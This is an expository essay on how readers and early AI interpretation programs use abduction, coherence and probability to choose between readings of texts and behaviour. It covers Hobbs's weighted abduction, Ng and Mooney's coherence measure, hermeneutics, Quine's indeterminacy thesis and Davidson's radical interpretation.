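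### The cost of a box in a pen

In *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation* (1990), the Berkeley computer scientists Norvig and Wilensky apply weighted abduction to Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box is in the pen." They warn that Hobbs and colleagues might have handled the sentence differently.

They assign a cost of 10 to assuming that there is a box, 10 to assuming that there is a pen, and 3 to assuming that the box is in the pen. The first two costs are high because someone who says "the box" and "the pen" expects the hearer to know which things he means. The third is low because the box's location is probably the new information. Assuming all three without explaining any of them has a total cost of 23.

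She can do better by using rules. One rule is that something is a pen if it is an enclosure, is fenced and meets certain other conditions. Each of these premises has a weight of 0.3, which means that its cost is 0.3 times that of the statement the interpreter is trying to prove. Each therefore has a cost of 3. Another rule is that one thing is in another if the second is an enclosure and the first is inside it. The weights here are 0.3 and 0.6, which give costs of 0.9 and 1.8. But she has already assumed that the pen is an enclosure, so she doesn't add the 0.9.

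| Assumption | Explaining nothing | Fenced enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| There is a box | 10 | 10 |
| There is a pen | 10 | |
| The thing is an enclosure | | 3 |
| It is fenced | | 3 |
| It meets the other conditions | | 3 |
| The box is in the pen | 3 | |
| The thing is an enclosure (again) | | 0 |
| The box is inside it | | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **23** | **20.8** |

Under the same rules, the writing pen reading has a total cost of 21.7. Assuming a writing pen has a cost of 9, the same as assuming a fenced enclosure, but the interpreter must also assume that the writing pen is an enclosure, which adds the extra 0.9. The interpreter therefore chooses the fenced enclosure, because it helps to explain both "pen" and "in". The method has no separate measure of coherence, but it gives connected readings a lower cost.

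The interpreter gets the right answer, but not for Bar-Hillel's reason, because none of these rules involves size. If we replaced the box with ink, kept the costs the same and gave her no rule about what writing pens contain, she would conclude that the ink was in a playpen. Norvig and Wilensky found a similar problem when they reversed the sentence. "The pen is in the box" has the same cost whether "pen" means a writing pen, a playpen or a female swan.

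### Ng and Mooney's measure

Hwee Tou Ng and Raymond Mooney wanted to measure connections directly. In *On the Role of Coherence in Abductive Explanation* (1990), they complained that most earlier researchers had relied on simplicity to choose between explanations, and gave a short text for which the simplest explanation is the wrong one: "John was happy. The exam was easy."

Their program, ACCEL, had three relevant rules: optimists are happy, people who succeed at something are happy, and anyone who studies for an easy exam and takes it succeeds. The program could therefore explain John's happiness by assuming that he is an optimist, or by assuming that he studied for the exam and took it. The first explanation is simpler because it needs one assumption instead of two. But it doesn't connect the exam to John, and most readers would think that the two are connected.

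To calculate coherence, we draw the explanation as a set of points, or *nodes*, one for each statement. An arrow goes from each premise to the statement it helps to prove. The statements that come from the text are called *observations*. Ng and Mooney define the coherence of an explanation, C, as:

C = Σ N(i, j) ÷ [N × l(l − 1)/2]

The symbols have these meanings:

- **l** is the number of observations, so l(l − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of observations.
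- **N** is the total number of nodes.
- **N(i, j)** is the number of nodes from which we can follow arrows to both observation i and observation j. A node counts as leading to itself.
- **Σ** means that we add up N(i, j) for every pair of observations.

The text about John contains four observations: someone is called John, he was happy, there was an exam, and it was easy. They form six pairs. The exam reading adds three more nodes, for studying, taking the exam and succeeding, which makes seven. We can follow the arrows from "there was an exam" to John's success and on to his happiness, so one node connects the exam with his happiness. In the same way, one node connects his happiness with the exam's being easy. No node connects any of the other four pairs. The coherence of the exam reading is therefore:

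C = (1 + 1) ÷ (7 × 6) = 2/42 ≈ 0.048

The optimist reading has only five nodes and one arrow, which leads from optimism to happiness. No node leads to two observations, so C is 0. The program uses the scores only to find the higher-scoring reading, so it doesn't matter that 0.048 is very low on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ng and Mooney also argue that their measure depends less than simplicity does on how someone happens to write the rules. Suppose we change the rules so that John can pass an easy exam without studying, but has to be wealthy as well as optimistic to be happy without one. The exam reading is now simpler, because it needs one assumption and the optimist reading needs two. The coherence scores hardly change. The exam reading rises to 2/36, or about 0.056, and the optimist reading stays at 0.

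The measure also helps decide how specific a reading should be. From "John went to the supermarket. He put on the uniform," a reader will probably conclude that John works there, although the author never mentions work. A program that may assume only what is in the text can't reach this conclusion. A program that must explain everything it can will reach it, but will also explain why the place was a supermarket and not some other workplace. The only rule it can use for this is about shopping, so it also assumes that somebody was shopping there.

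ACCEL adds an explanation only if it makes the whole more coherent. The assumption about work connects the supermarket with the uniform, so the program keeps it, with a score of 0.0537. The assumption about shopping would add two nodes without connecting anything new in the text, lowering the score to 0.0474, so the program doesn't add it.

Ng and Mooney reported that ACCEL chose the best reading every time, but they tested only about half a dozen short texts and wrote the rules themselves. Finding the most coherent reading could also take a long time. A complete search for the best explanation of the two sentences about the supermarket took more than three hours on their machine. A search that kept only the most promising explanations at each stage found the same answer in less than a minute.

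### What the measure rewards

Norvig and Wilensky agreed that coherence matters more than simplicity in the exam example, but they didn't think Ng and Mooney had measured it correctly. They mainly objected that the measure encourages endless chains of explanation. If a node connects two observations, anything that explains that node also connects them, however unlikely the explanation is.

The exam example shows how this happens. Suppose we give the program a rule that examiners who are in love set easy exams. It can now explain the easy exam by assuming that the examiner was in love. This adds one node, with arrows leading to the easy exam and, through John's success, to his happiness. The score rises from 2/42 to 3/48, or about 0.063. Another rule about why examiners fall in love can raise it to 4/54, or about 0.074. An idle assumption, such as the one about shopping, lowers the score,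 but a fanciful one raises it if it explains something that already connects two parts of the text.

The measure also rewards connections that the author may not have intended. Norvig and Wilensky give the example "John was 22 years old. He lives in California." This is a good way to begin a story, and the author is probably just introducing John. But a program could score higher by assuming that John moved to California because he thought it was a good place for 22-year-olds. Hobbs could say that both sentences provide background for what comes next. Ng and Mooney's measure gives no credit for that because it counts only explanations.

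Another difficulty is that two explanations together can score higher than either alone. If John is wondering about lunch when it starts to rain, and he runs into a restaurant, he probably wants both food and shelter, so accepting both explanations is right. But suppose Jack wants to tie a mattress to the roof of his car, also feels like killing himself, and gets some rope. The people Norvig and Wilensky asked mostly saw two possible purposes for the rope and couldn't choose between them. The measure would give a higher score to the conclusion that Jack had both purposes, because it connects the rope with more of the text.

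These examples suggest that an interpreter needs to know how probable a connection is as well as how much it connects. Norvig and Wilensky make this point, and Ng and Mooney allow for something similar, since they presented coherence as the primary criterion and used simplicity to break ties. But simplicity can't rule out the reading with the lovesick examiner, because that reading is more coherent than its rivals and there is no tie to break.

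### Objections to costs and proofs

Norvig and Wilensky also criticised Hobbs and colleagues for using one number to measure several things. When a magician pulls a rabbit out of a hat, the hypothesis that it appeared there by magic explains the event perfectly but has a very high assumption cost. The hypothesis that he used sleight of hand has a low cost but explains much less, since it leaves out how he did it. They therefore thought an interpreter should keep the cost of an assumption separate from how well it explains the event.

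Bayes' rule does make a similar distinction, between likelihood and prior probability. Magic has a high likelihood, because it would make the rabbit's appearance unsurprising, but a tiny prior probability. The rule then combines the two into one number, which is enough for somebody who only wants to know what to believe. But she can't tell from that number whether to keep looking for a better explanation. A rival magician who wants to steal the trick will need a fuller explanation than "sleight of hand", though that may satisfy a spectator.

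It is unclear what the costs measure. To stop the program from interpreting a pen in a box as a swan, Norvig and Wilensky had to adjust the weights to reflect how common each meaning of "pen" is. The same weights were already supposed to reflect probability and how closely ideas are related. We can dispute a translator's claim that "lock" has a probability of 0.87, but it is hard to dispute a cost of 20.8. The correct interpretation of "pen" had a total cost less than a tenth below that of the incorrect one, and the totals don't show that one was right and the other wrong.

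A method that always picks the lowest-cost reading can also be dangerous. Norvig and Wilensky imagine a driver who is about to enter a junction when a traffic officer calls out either "Don't stop" or "Don't. Stop." The method chooses the lower-cost reading even if the difference is tiny, but in that case the driver should slow down and look at the officer again. He needs to know how much better the preferred reading is and what would happen if it were wrong. With probabilities, he would at least know the first of these.

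A more serious objection is that Hobbs and colleagues explain why a text would be *true*, whereas interpreters usually want to know why somebody *said* it. Norvig and Wilensky's example is "Mary said she had killed herself." With their numbers, an interpreter can assume that Mary said it and that she did it, at a total cost of 6, without noticing that the two conflict. If the interpreter also infers that a speaker must be alive and a suicide must be dead, she finds the contradiction, and any penalty for it raises the total above 6. The method therefore selects the reading in which she misses the contradiction. Norvig and Wilensky suggest that interpreters should have to explain the obvious consequences of a text as well as the text itself.

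That would expose the contradiction but wouldn't remove the underlying problem. A sensible hearer might decide that Mary was lying, or that the person who told him about Mary was. A model can allow for Mary's lie, because it could still be true that she said it. But a model that searches only for ways the text could be true can't produce the interpretation that the person telling us is lying. It would also misread irony, such as when somebody calls a thoroughly unpleasant man "a real sweetheart", because it would search for a way the remark could be true.

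Hobbs largely accepted this. In *Intention, Information, and Structure in Discourse*, he replied by putting the account of a remark's content inside an account of why the speaker made it, as he did with "Boys will be boys". Another of his examples was a real exchange between an expert and an apprentice who was repairing an air compressor in another room. When the expert told her to use a ratchet wrench, she typed, "What's a ratchet wrench?" He told her that it was between the wheel puller and the box wrenches, rather than defining it. He had worked out that she wanted to know what it was so that she could find it, and to find it so that she could use it.

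Hobbs added that the speaker's intentions alone don help an interpreter much. A hearer who has never met the phrase "coin copier" will get more help from thinking about coins and copiers than from knowing that it means whatever the speaker intended. Some listeners also have little interest in the speaker's plan, such as a spy who overhears a technician's careless remark and wants to know what it reveals about the machine.

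This reply answers the objection in principle. If we have to explain why somebody said something, one possible explanation is that he wanted to deceive us. Hobbs would have to change some of his rules, since one of them is that telling people something causes them to know it, and nobody can know a falsehood. But he could keep the method of proof, because the objection shows only that Hobbs and colleagues began with the wrong thing to prove.

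Norvig and Wilensky use their best-known example, "Jack got a rope. He killed himself", against a different model, by Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman, which replaced costs with probabilities of events in the real world. Readers who take the two sentences as a story conclude that Jack hanged himself, but if the sentences only list two events in his life, he may have bought the rope years earlier to tow a car. Even when the model assumed that the two events happened close together, it gave hanging a probability of only about 0.3.

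This model misses a distinction that the translator of the *Schloss* story had to make, between how often something happens and how often an author would mention it. Suppose, for illustration, that hanging does have a probability of 0.3 given the events alone, and that an author would mention the rope nine times in ten if Jack had used it and one time in twenty if he hadn't. Multiplying gives 0.27 for hanging and 0.035 for everything else, so the probability of hanging rises to about 0.89. The example is therefore a good objection to using the wrong probabilities, but not to using probability itself. Norvig and Wilensky note that Charniak and Goldman had sketched a theory of what speakers choose to mention, but hadn't developed it.

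The rope example does not refute interpretation by proof either. An interpreter using Hobbs's method would look for a relation between the sentences because they are adjacent, and hanging provides one. If anything, the method leads interpreters to look for relations too readily. They would look for the same relation if the sentences were neighbouring entries in a police officer's notebook, unless they also considered why the officer had written them down.

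Hobbs himself found a case that is harder to handle by proof. A business article described a "stunning reversal" for one of Silicon Valley's fastest growing companies. Readers see at once that the fast growth made the reversal stunning. But an interpreter can't discover this by proving the reversal from the growth, since growth normally leads to more growth. If the two facts were in separate sentences, she would look for a violated expectation because the method requires her to connect neighbouring sentences, but it gives her no reason to look within a single clause. The connection is easy to understand in terms of likelihood, because an author reporting a reversal has a good reason to mention the growth that made it news.

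### Thagard's theory

At about the same time, the philosopher Paul Thagard developed his own theory of coherence. *Explanatory coherence* (1989) is mainly about how scientists choose between hypotheses, though Thagard meant the theory to cover everyday reasoning too. He treats coherence as a relation between two statements. Some pairs, such as contradictory statements, *incohere*, or resist holding together. Whether to accept a statement depends on how well it coheres with the rest, though reports of observations also have some credibility of their own.

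The central principle, as Thagard states it in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, is that if several statements together explain another, each coheres with it and with the others. The more statements the explanation needs, the weaker each link is. In the exam reading, four statements together explain John's success: there was an exam, it was easy, he studied for it and he took it. Each therefore coheres with his success a quarter as strongly as a statement that explained it alone would.

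Thagard thus builds a preference for simplicity into coherence. Ng and Mooney objected that he had combined separate criteria into one measure, which is close to Norvig and Wilensky's complaint about costs. Keeping simplicity and connection separate helps explain why one reading beat another, because the optimist reading is simpler and the exam reading is better connected.

Thagard also counts analogy toward coherence, which Ng and Mooney's measure leaves out. Suppose Ibsen had put a mysterious visitor into another play, and critics had good evidence that this visitor was a self-portrait. On Thagard's theory, the analogy would lend some support to Svenden's reading of the stranger in *Peer Gynt*, although neither character explains anything about the other. That seems right, since an author who has put himself into one play is more likely to have done so in another.

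### What became of the abductive programme

Hobbs, Thagard, Ng and Mooney, and Norvig and Wilensky all contributed to a symposium on automated abduction at Stanford in March 1990. In *Working Notes of the 1990 Spring Symposium on Automated Abduction*, O'Rorke (1990) describes the discussions as sometimes quite heated. One participant complained that letting a particular speaker take part was "like inviting a creationist to a scientific meeting".

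Most language researchers soon turned to statistical methods, and later to neural networks. *Deep Natural Language Understanding of News Text* (Shree, Liu and colleagues, 2019) recounts how a smaller group kept working on abduction. Ekaterina Ovchinnikova, a member of this group, and her colleagues showed that the weights in weighted abduction can't be interpreted as probabilities. Andrew Gordon then proposed *Etcetera Abduction*, a version in which each assumption that "certain other conditions hold" has a probability, and the best interpretation is the most probable set of assumptions. The numbers therefore have a definite meaning, which the costs in weighted abduction lacked.

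The lack of knowledge, a difficulty Bar-Hillel would have recognised, was harder to overcome. Hobbs admitted that in his examples he had "cavalierly assumed the most convenient axioms". Shree and colleagues, who included Gordon and Hobbs, tried to interpret a news paragraph of four sentences and 75 words about how Uber manages its drivers. They wrote 80 rules by hand, including rules about what it means for one thing to reflect another and why a company might dislike being unable to control its workers. They also translated the paragraph into logic by hand, because the automatic translation contained too many mistakes.

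With this help, the program produced the interpretation the researchers wanted. For instance, it identified "this fundamental problem" in the next paragraph as the damage that Uber's lack of control did to its service. At first, it too readily merged different things because they shared a property. A program that does this may treat a dog and a cat as one creature because both are animals. The researchers largely fixed this by preventing the program from merging things with incompatible properties.

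The experiment shows that a program can connect the parts of a real paragraph by proof if somebody supplies the right knowledge. It provides much less evidence about whether the program can choose between interpretations. The researchers wrote only the rules that the correct interpretation needed, and gave them arbitrary probabilities, so a wrong interpretation had little chance to compete.

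## When a coherent reading is wrong

A wrong reading can fit the context better than the right one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, say a cricket bat, and everyone else in the room can see that. They assume she is talking about the cricket bat, but she meant the animal.

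Their reading connects her remark with an object in plain view, gives her a reason for mentioning it and makes what she said true. To reach the right reading, they would have to suppose that she had mistaken a cricket bat for an animal, and nothing she has said or done suggests that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her hearers could hardly accept this rationally as long as they assume that she is sincere and cooperative.

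Coherence is evidence of what somebody meant, but it can mislead, and here the hearers reasoned well and still got the wrong answer. Sita's meaning depends on what she thought was in the window, and they relied on what they could see there themselves. This usually works, because people in the same room mostly see the same things. But if they discover that she left her glasses upstairs, or if she adds "Don't frighten it", the animal becomes the more likely reading.

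Sometimes even knowing everything about a speaker would not be enough to interpret her words. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases, Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the person meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." What she has reported depends on that person's intention, so her hearers could know everything Sita believes and still not know which kind of bat it was.

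### Does public meaning override intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the view that what a person says is whatever a reasonable hearer would take her to have said. On that view, the hearers were right, and Sita accidentally said something true about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which makes sense only if she was talking about an animal. They offer no survey, and some people may hesitate.

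Hattiangadi and Schoubye do accept that conventions prevent a speaker from making a word mean whatever she likes, as Humpty Dumpty claimed to do. But both meanings of "bat" are conventional, so Sita isn't inventing one. She also thinks everyone can see the animal, so she has every reason to expect them to understand her, unlike the speaker in Toronto who has no reason to expect Canadians to understand "boot" as part of a car.

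The reply is more convincing when other people have to rely on the words. If two companies sign a contract, a court will generally hold them to what a reasonable person would have understood by it, even if one of them privately meant something else. But the court is deciding what the company is bound by, not what it meant. Sita's friends would likewise have misunderstood her even if they insisted that her words were about a cricket bat.

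### The hermeneutic circle

Sita's friends can ask her what she meant, but someone reading an old text often has only the text, and has to interpret each passage in the light of other passages that also need interpreting. In 1808 the German philologist Friedrich Ast wrote that the basic law of understanding is to find the spirit of the whole through its parts and to grasp the parts through the whole. The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher adopted this principle, known as the *hermeneutic circle*, in a lecture of 1829, as Mantzavinos recounts.

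Bisschop points out that we don't have to understand the whole before any part, or some part before the whole. If both were required, we could never understand anything. Someone may know what a Hebrew word usually means without knowing how it is used in a particular verse. Less often, we understand something about the whole first. A person who opens a newspaper in a language she can't read may recognise a weather map, and so know that the text beside it is a forecast before she understands a word of it.

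The philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller argued in 1979, in an essay translated into Spanish as *La canción de Walther von der Vogelweide* (2020), that the "circle" is a family of difficulties, and that none of those interpreters face is logically circular. A circular proof uses its own conclusion as a premise, whereas a reader of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* needs his theory of meaning to follow the book but can learn the theory only from the book. She can solve this problem by guessing at the theory, seeing how many passages it makes sense of, and trying another if it fails.

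Stegmüller's main example was the song by Walther von der Vogelweide in which a man offers a girl a garland. In one stanza, the speaker praises the other person's looks and promises a garland in return for something the song has not yet mentioned. The scholar Peter Wapnewski thought the girl was speaking, and moved the stanza to after she accepts the man's gift. This makes the song a *pastourelle*, a type of poem in which a knight meets a country girl and they become lovers. Gerhard Hahn thought the man was still speaking and left the stanza where it was. He then had to suppose that the song mentions three garlands: one of real flowers, one of jewels that the man only wishes he had, and one that the couple might make later. According to Stegmüller, each side could answer all of the other's arguments.

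He found the same kind of deadlock in astronomy. The light of the quasar 3C 273 was much redder than astronomers expected, and the only two causes they knew of both seemed impossible. If strong gravity had reddened the light, the quasar would be a tiny, dense star so close to us that it would have disturbed the planets' orbits enough for Kepler to notice. If the quasar was rushing away from us, it had to be about two billion light years away. But its brightness changed within days, so it could be only a few light days across, and nobody could explain how something so small could shine so brightly.

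Interpreters and astronomers are in the same position, yet only interpretation looks circular. Stegmüller's explanation is that experts gradually build their background knowledge into their descriptions of the facts. Someone who has studied Walther's song for years sees a stanza spoken by the girl, rather than three manuscripts and a hypothesis about who is speaking, and then finds in the "facts" the reading he put there. An experienced astronomer does the same when he says that the observations *show* that the quasar is more than 6,000 light years away. People who disagree can fix this by going back to what they both accept and treating everything else as a hypothesis again. This can be hard, but the problem is one of method and can occur in any science.

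Mantzavinos, in *What Kind of Problem is the Hermeneutic Circle?*, agrees that the circle is neither a circular proof nor a circular definition. He thinks the problem of parts and wholes arises when people form readings, not when they test them, and that it is a question for psychologists who study how we process language. That seems right about a reader puzzling over an unfamiliar word, but Wapnewski and Hahn had already formed their readings and still disagreed about which features of the song counted as evidence.

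### How independent evidence helps

The philosopher Susan Haack compares justified belief to a crossword, in which crossing answers partly support one another. This circularity is harmless because each answer also has its own clue. Without the clues, we could fill the grid in many ways, and the fact that the words interlocked would be no evidence that they were right.

Wapnewski seems to have understood this. If the girl speaks the disputed stanza, it follows almost immediately that the stanza belongs after her acceptance, so he could have inferred the new order from his view about the speaker. Instead, he gave separate evidence for the speaker and for the order. Hahn compared the song with other pastourelles. They stress the difference in rank between the knight and the girl, which Walther leaves us to guess, and unlike Walther's song, they contain no dances or dreams. Hinz (2008), in *Zu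 den Deutungen von Walther von der Vogelweides Lied von der Traumliebe*, set out to refute some of the competing hypotheses instead of accepting a dilemma.

Independent evidence ended the deadlock over quasars. Astronomers found galaxies around them, at the great distances that the second hypothesis required, and they now think the light comes from gas falling towards an enormous black hole. Similar evidence about Walther's song may never turn up, but a newly discovered manuscript with the stanzas in Wapnewski's order would strongly support his reading.

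### Readings that the interpreter makes fit

In James Thurber's comic story *The Macbeth Murder Mystery*, an American woman buys *Macbeth* thinking it is a detective story, and reads it as one. She decides that Macbeth can't have killed the king, because the obvious suspect never turns out to be guilty and Shakespeare was too clever to give the answer away so early. She suspects Macduff. A later theory is that Lady Macbeth's father did it and hid in the king's bed when he heard somebody coming. This explains why Lady Macbeth says that the sleeping king looked like her father.

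The theory is absurd but coherent. It even connects a line that most readers pass over with the solution to the crime. But the woman's assumption about what kind of text she is reading protects her theory from the evidence. The more the play incriminates Macbeth, the more obvious a suspect he is, and so the more certain she becomes that he is innocent. To refute her, we need evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption. Shakespeare wrote the play more than two centuries before detective stories became a recognised genre, and Macbeth kills the king in the chronicle that Shakespeare took the plot from.

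E. D. Hirsch thought that serious critics faced the same danger. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), he warned that an appeal to coherence can be circular, because each reading helps to create the context that supports it. His example was a short poem by Wordsworth about a dead girl, usually called Lucy, who now neither hears nor sees and is "rolled round" with the earth, among rocks, stones and trees. Cleanth Brooks saw the rocks and stones as dead things and thought the poem expressed the speaker's horror at Lucy's lifelessness. F. W. Bateson saw them as alive and thought the poem was consoling, because Lucy had become part of the life of nature. Both readings are coherent, and rereading the poem won't settle which one Wordsworth intended.

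Hirsch's remedy was to ask which reading is more probable given everything else we know, and to base the judgment on the narrowest class of similar cases for which there is evidence. What Wordsworth felt about rocks when he wrote this poem is therefore much better evidence than what English poets usually felt about them. Hirsch argued that Wordsworth thought of nature as living at the time, so Bateson's reading was more likely to be right. He accepted that new evidence could reverse this judgment.

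The philosopher Charles Taylor held that the only grounds we can give for a reading are other readings. This seems to count against Hirsch, since we know what Wordsworth thought about nature mainly by interpreting his other poems and his letters. But critics don't interpret the letters by assuming that Bateson is right about Lucy. They could be wrong about the letters too, but it would be a coincidence if their separate mistakes all favoured the same reading of the poem.

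*The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* objects instead to Hirsch's attempt to base interpretation on a calculus of probabilities. On this view, interpreters argue for readings rather than test them, appealing to principles their audience accepts, and they aim for agreement. But Hirsch doesn't need precise numbers, and neither did the translator of *Schloss*. Agreement is also a poor substitute for evidence, since everyone in the room with Sita would agree that she meant the cricket bat.

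### Gadamer on expectations

Hirsch wrote partly in opposition to the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who thought that an interpreter's expectations make understanding possible. In *Truth and Method* (1960), Gadamer argued that a reader forms an idea of the whole text as soon as she understands any of it, and can do so only because she already expects something. She revises this idea as she reads. He called such expectations *prejudices*, in the old sense of judgments made beforehand, and he thought the Enlightenment had been wrong to treat them all as faults. We inherit many of them from a tradition that also includes the text, so we can't get rid of them before we read.

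Gadamer was surely right that nobody reads without expectations, since a reader must at least expect the words to be in a language. But as Bisschop points out, expectations can distort our understanding as well as assist it, and further reading won't necessarily correct them. Gadamer held that we can tell whether we have understood a text correctly by checking whether every detail fits the whole, and that arbitrary expectations fail when we try to work them out. The woman in Thurber's story is a counterexample, because her expectations are arbitrary and still work out well.

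Gadamer could reply that he was answering another question. *Transcendental Hermeneutics* (Lazurca, 2025) quotes his statement that he did not intend to write a manual for guiding understanding. He wanted to describe what happens when we understand something, and he cared more about the truth we find in a text than about what was in its author's mind. This is a fair defence of his project, but it doesn't answer Hirsch's question: if two people reading the same text at the same time disagree about its meaning, how do we decide which of them is more nearly right?

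### Quine and the rabbit

Some philosophers have doubted that evidence could ever decide which reading is correct. Lazurca describes the "exegetical sceptics" of eighteenth-century Germany, who argued that any test of a correct reading needs a proof that the test is sound, and that we would need another test to recognise the proof. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Word and Object* (1960), arguing that there may be no fact about which reading is correct.

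Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn a language that nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts. The linguist could point first at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether *this* gavagai is the same as *that* one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal. But to ask the question, the linguist has to know which expression means "is the same as". If the expression he uses means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say yes.

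Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that all fitted everything the speakers would ever say or do, yet gave incompatible translations. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*. He later conceded that "gavagai" illustrates only part of it, uncertainty about what single terms refer to, because all the manuals agree about when a speaker would say "gavagai" as a sentence.

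Sita's friends could get the evidence they lack by asking her, and the two readings of "bat" lead us to expect different behaviour. If she means the animal, she may open the window to let it fly away. Quine's linguist, by contrast, already has all the evidence there could be, and it still doesn't favour one manual over the others. Quine also thought there was no hidden fact for the linguist to discover, so if he is right, none of these manuals is wrong.

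Noam Chomsky replied that evidence never forces us to accept one theory in science either. We don't conclude from this that physics has no facts to discover, he argued, so we shouldn't conclude it about meaning. Quine answered that the cases differ, because the choice between manuals would remain open even if we knew every truth about the physical world. This assumes that facts about meaning would have to show up in physics or in behaviour. John Searle rejected that assumption because he knew that when he said "rabbit" he meant a rabbit and not a rabbit part, and he thought any theory implying otherwise must be false.

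Gareth Evans looked at how words combine. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, we would expect speakers to say "white gavagai" when they saw a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they say it only when the whole animal is white, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". A defender of the rival manual can save it by translating the speakers' word for "white" as "part of a white animal", but then it is hard to explain why people who talk about parts never mention a part's colour. Evans's argument gives the linguist a reason to prefer the ordinary manual, though it doesn't prove that no other manual is acceptable. Quine agreed that any sensible linguist would choose "rabbit", but denied that she would have discovered a fact by doing so.

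### Coherence and probability

Even when there is a fact to discover, a more coherent reading isn't always more probable. One reason is that we can often make a reading more coherent by adding to it, as when bringing in Lady Macbeth's father explains an extra line. But a longer story can't be more probable than a shorter one it contains. A fairer comparison is between readings that start out equally probable and have equally good evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that even then, the more coherent reading isn't guaranteed to be more probable.

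Imagine two readings of an old diary. Each consists of three claims, and for each claim a different source reports that it is true. The sources are equally reliable and haven't influenced one another. We can express their reliability by a ratio, *x*, which is the probability that a source would make its report if the claim were false, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim were true. The smaller *x* is, the better the source. Every false claim makes the set of reports less probable by a factor of *x*. If *a*₀ is the initial probability that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is, and so on, Bayes' rule gives:

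P(all three true | reports) = *a*₀ ÷ (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false (*a*₀) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One false (*a*₁) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Two false (*a*₂) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All three false (*a*₃) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Probability after good reports (*x* = 0.1)** | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| **Probability after poor reports (*x* = 0.5)** | 0.30 | 0.28 |

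Readings A and B both start with a probability of 0.1. If the more coherent reading were always more probable, other things being equal, B would have to be more coherent than A when the sources are good and less coherent when they are poor. But coherence is a relation between the claims, so it doesn't change with the reliability of whoever reported them. No measure of coherence, including Ng and Mooney's, can therefore guarantee that the more coherent reading is more probable, even when other things are equal.

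Erik Olsson proved a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for cases in which we don't know how reliable the sources are. Bovens and Hartmann draw the milder conclusion that we can rank some sets of claims by coherence but not others. For some pairs, one set is more probable however reliable the sources are, so we can reasonably call that set more coherent.

Despite these results, agreement can still be good evidence. Suppose that a diarist mentions "the village", which could be any of a hundred places, all equally likely at first. A friend wrote down which one he thought she meant. He is right about such things half the time, and otherwise is equally likely to name any of the other ninety-nine. The village he names therefore has a probability of 0.5. If a second friend, equally reliable, independently names the same village, the probability rises to 0.99, because two people who were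 both wrong would rarely name the same village. But if the second friend copied the first one's note, the probability stays at 0.5.

Agreement helps here because each friend is somewhat reliable and neither relied on the other. If both had been guessing at random, we would have learned nothing from their agreement. Sita's hearers may be excellent judges of what people mean, but they all reached the same conclusion from the same view of the window, so a tenth person's agreement adds almost nothing to the first person's judgement. A neighbour who had just heard her asking a wildlife charity for advice on the telephone would give us better evidence than all of them.

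## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

Sita's friends misunderstood her remark about the bat because they were wrong about what she believed. Anyone who infers a person's goals from her actions can make the same mistake, because actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. Grice's man running from a bull is easy to interpret only because we assume he has seen the bull and thinks it dangerous.

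Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, a student who leaves his room one Sunday morning and walks to the campus library, which is closed on Sundays. At least two explanations fit his walk:

- He wants to borrow a book, and he believes that the library is open.
- He wants to return a book, and he believes that the library is closed but has a drop box outside.

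We could infer Harold's goal from his behaviour if we knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if we knew his goal. We know neither, so we have to compare combinations of beliefs and goals.

Suppose Harold now pulls at the front door. This makes sense if he wants to borrow a book and thinks the library is open, but it makes little sense if he came to use the drop box. If he walks past the door and pushes a book through a slot in the wall, he has almost certainly come to return it. We can infer his belief and his goal together from either act.

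If a man pulls at a library door, that doesn't prove he thought the library was open. He might need a book so badly that he tried the door even though he was almost sure he wouldn't get in. The less he expected to get in, the more he must have wanted the book. Baker and colleagues point out that this explanation would be more plausible if he turned up at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday, when most people would expect a library to be open.

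In *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference*, Bridewell and Langley (2011) describe people as filling the gaps in what they observe with default assumptions, including assumptions about what others believe and want. Conclusions reached this way are not deduced from the observed behaviour.

### Radical interpretation

When we interpret Harold, we already know a great deal, such as what students do in libraries. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin without such knowledge. *Radical interpretation* is the task of working out what a person means and believes without knowing either in advance. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, the interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. In one of Davidson's examples, a man called Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him.

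To conclude that the sentence means that it is raining, the interpreter has to assume that Kurt can usually tell when it is raining. If he always mistook wet weather for dry, his sentence could mean that it is dry. Which sentences he holds true depends on what they mean and on what he believes, just as Harold's walk depended on his belief and his goal. Davidson's solution was for the interpreter to assume that Kurt believes what she would believe in his position, and to use this to work out what his sentences mean.

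That assumption is part of the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should prefer readings on which the agent is largely consistent, rational and right. Davidson's version has two parts. First, the interpreter assumes that Kurt reasons logically and that his beliefs mostly agree with one another. (Davidson called this part "coherence", but it doesn't require the beliefs to explain or support one another.) Second, she assumes that Kurt is mostly right, especially about things in plain view.

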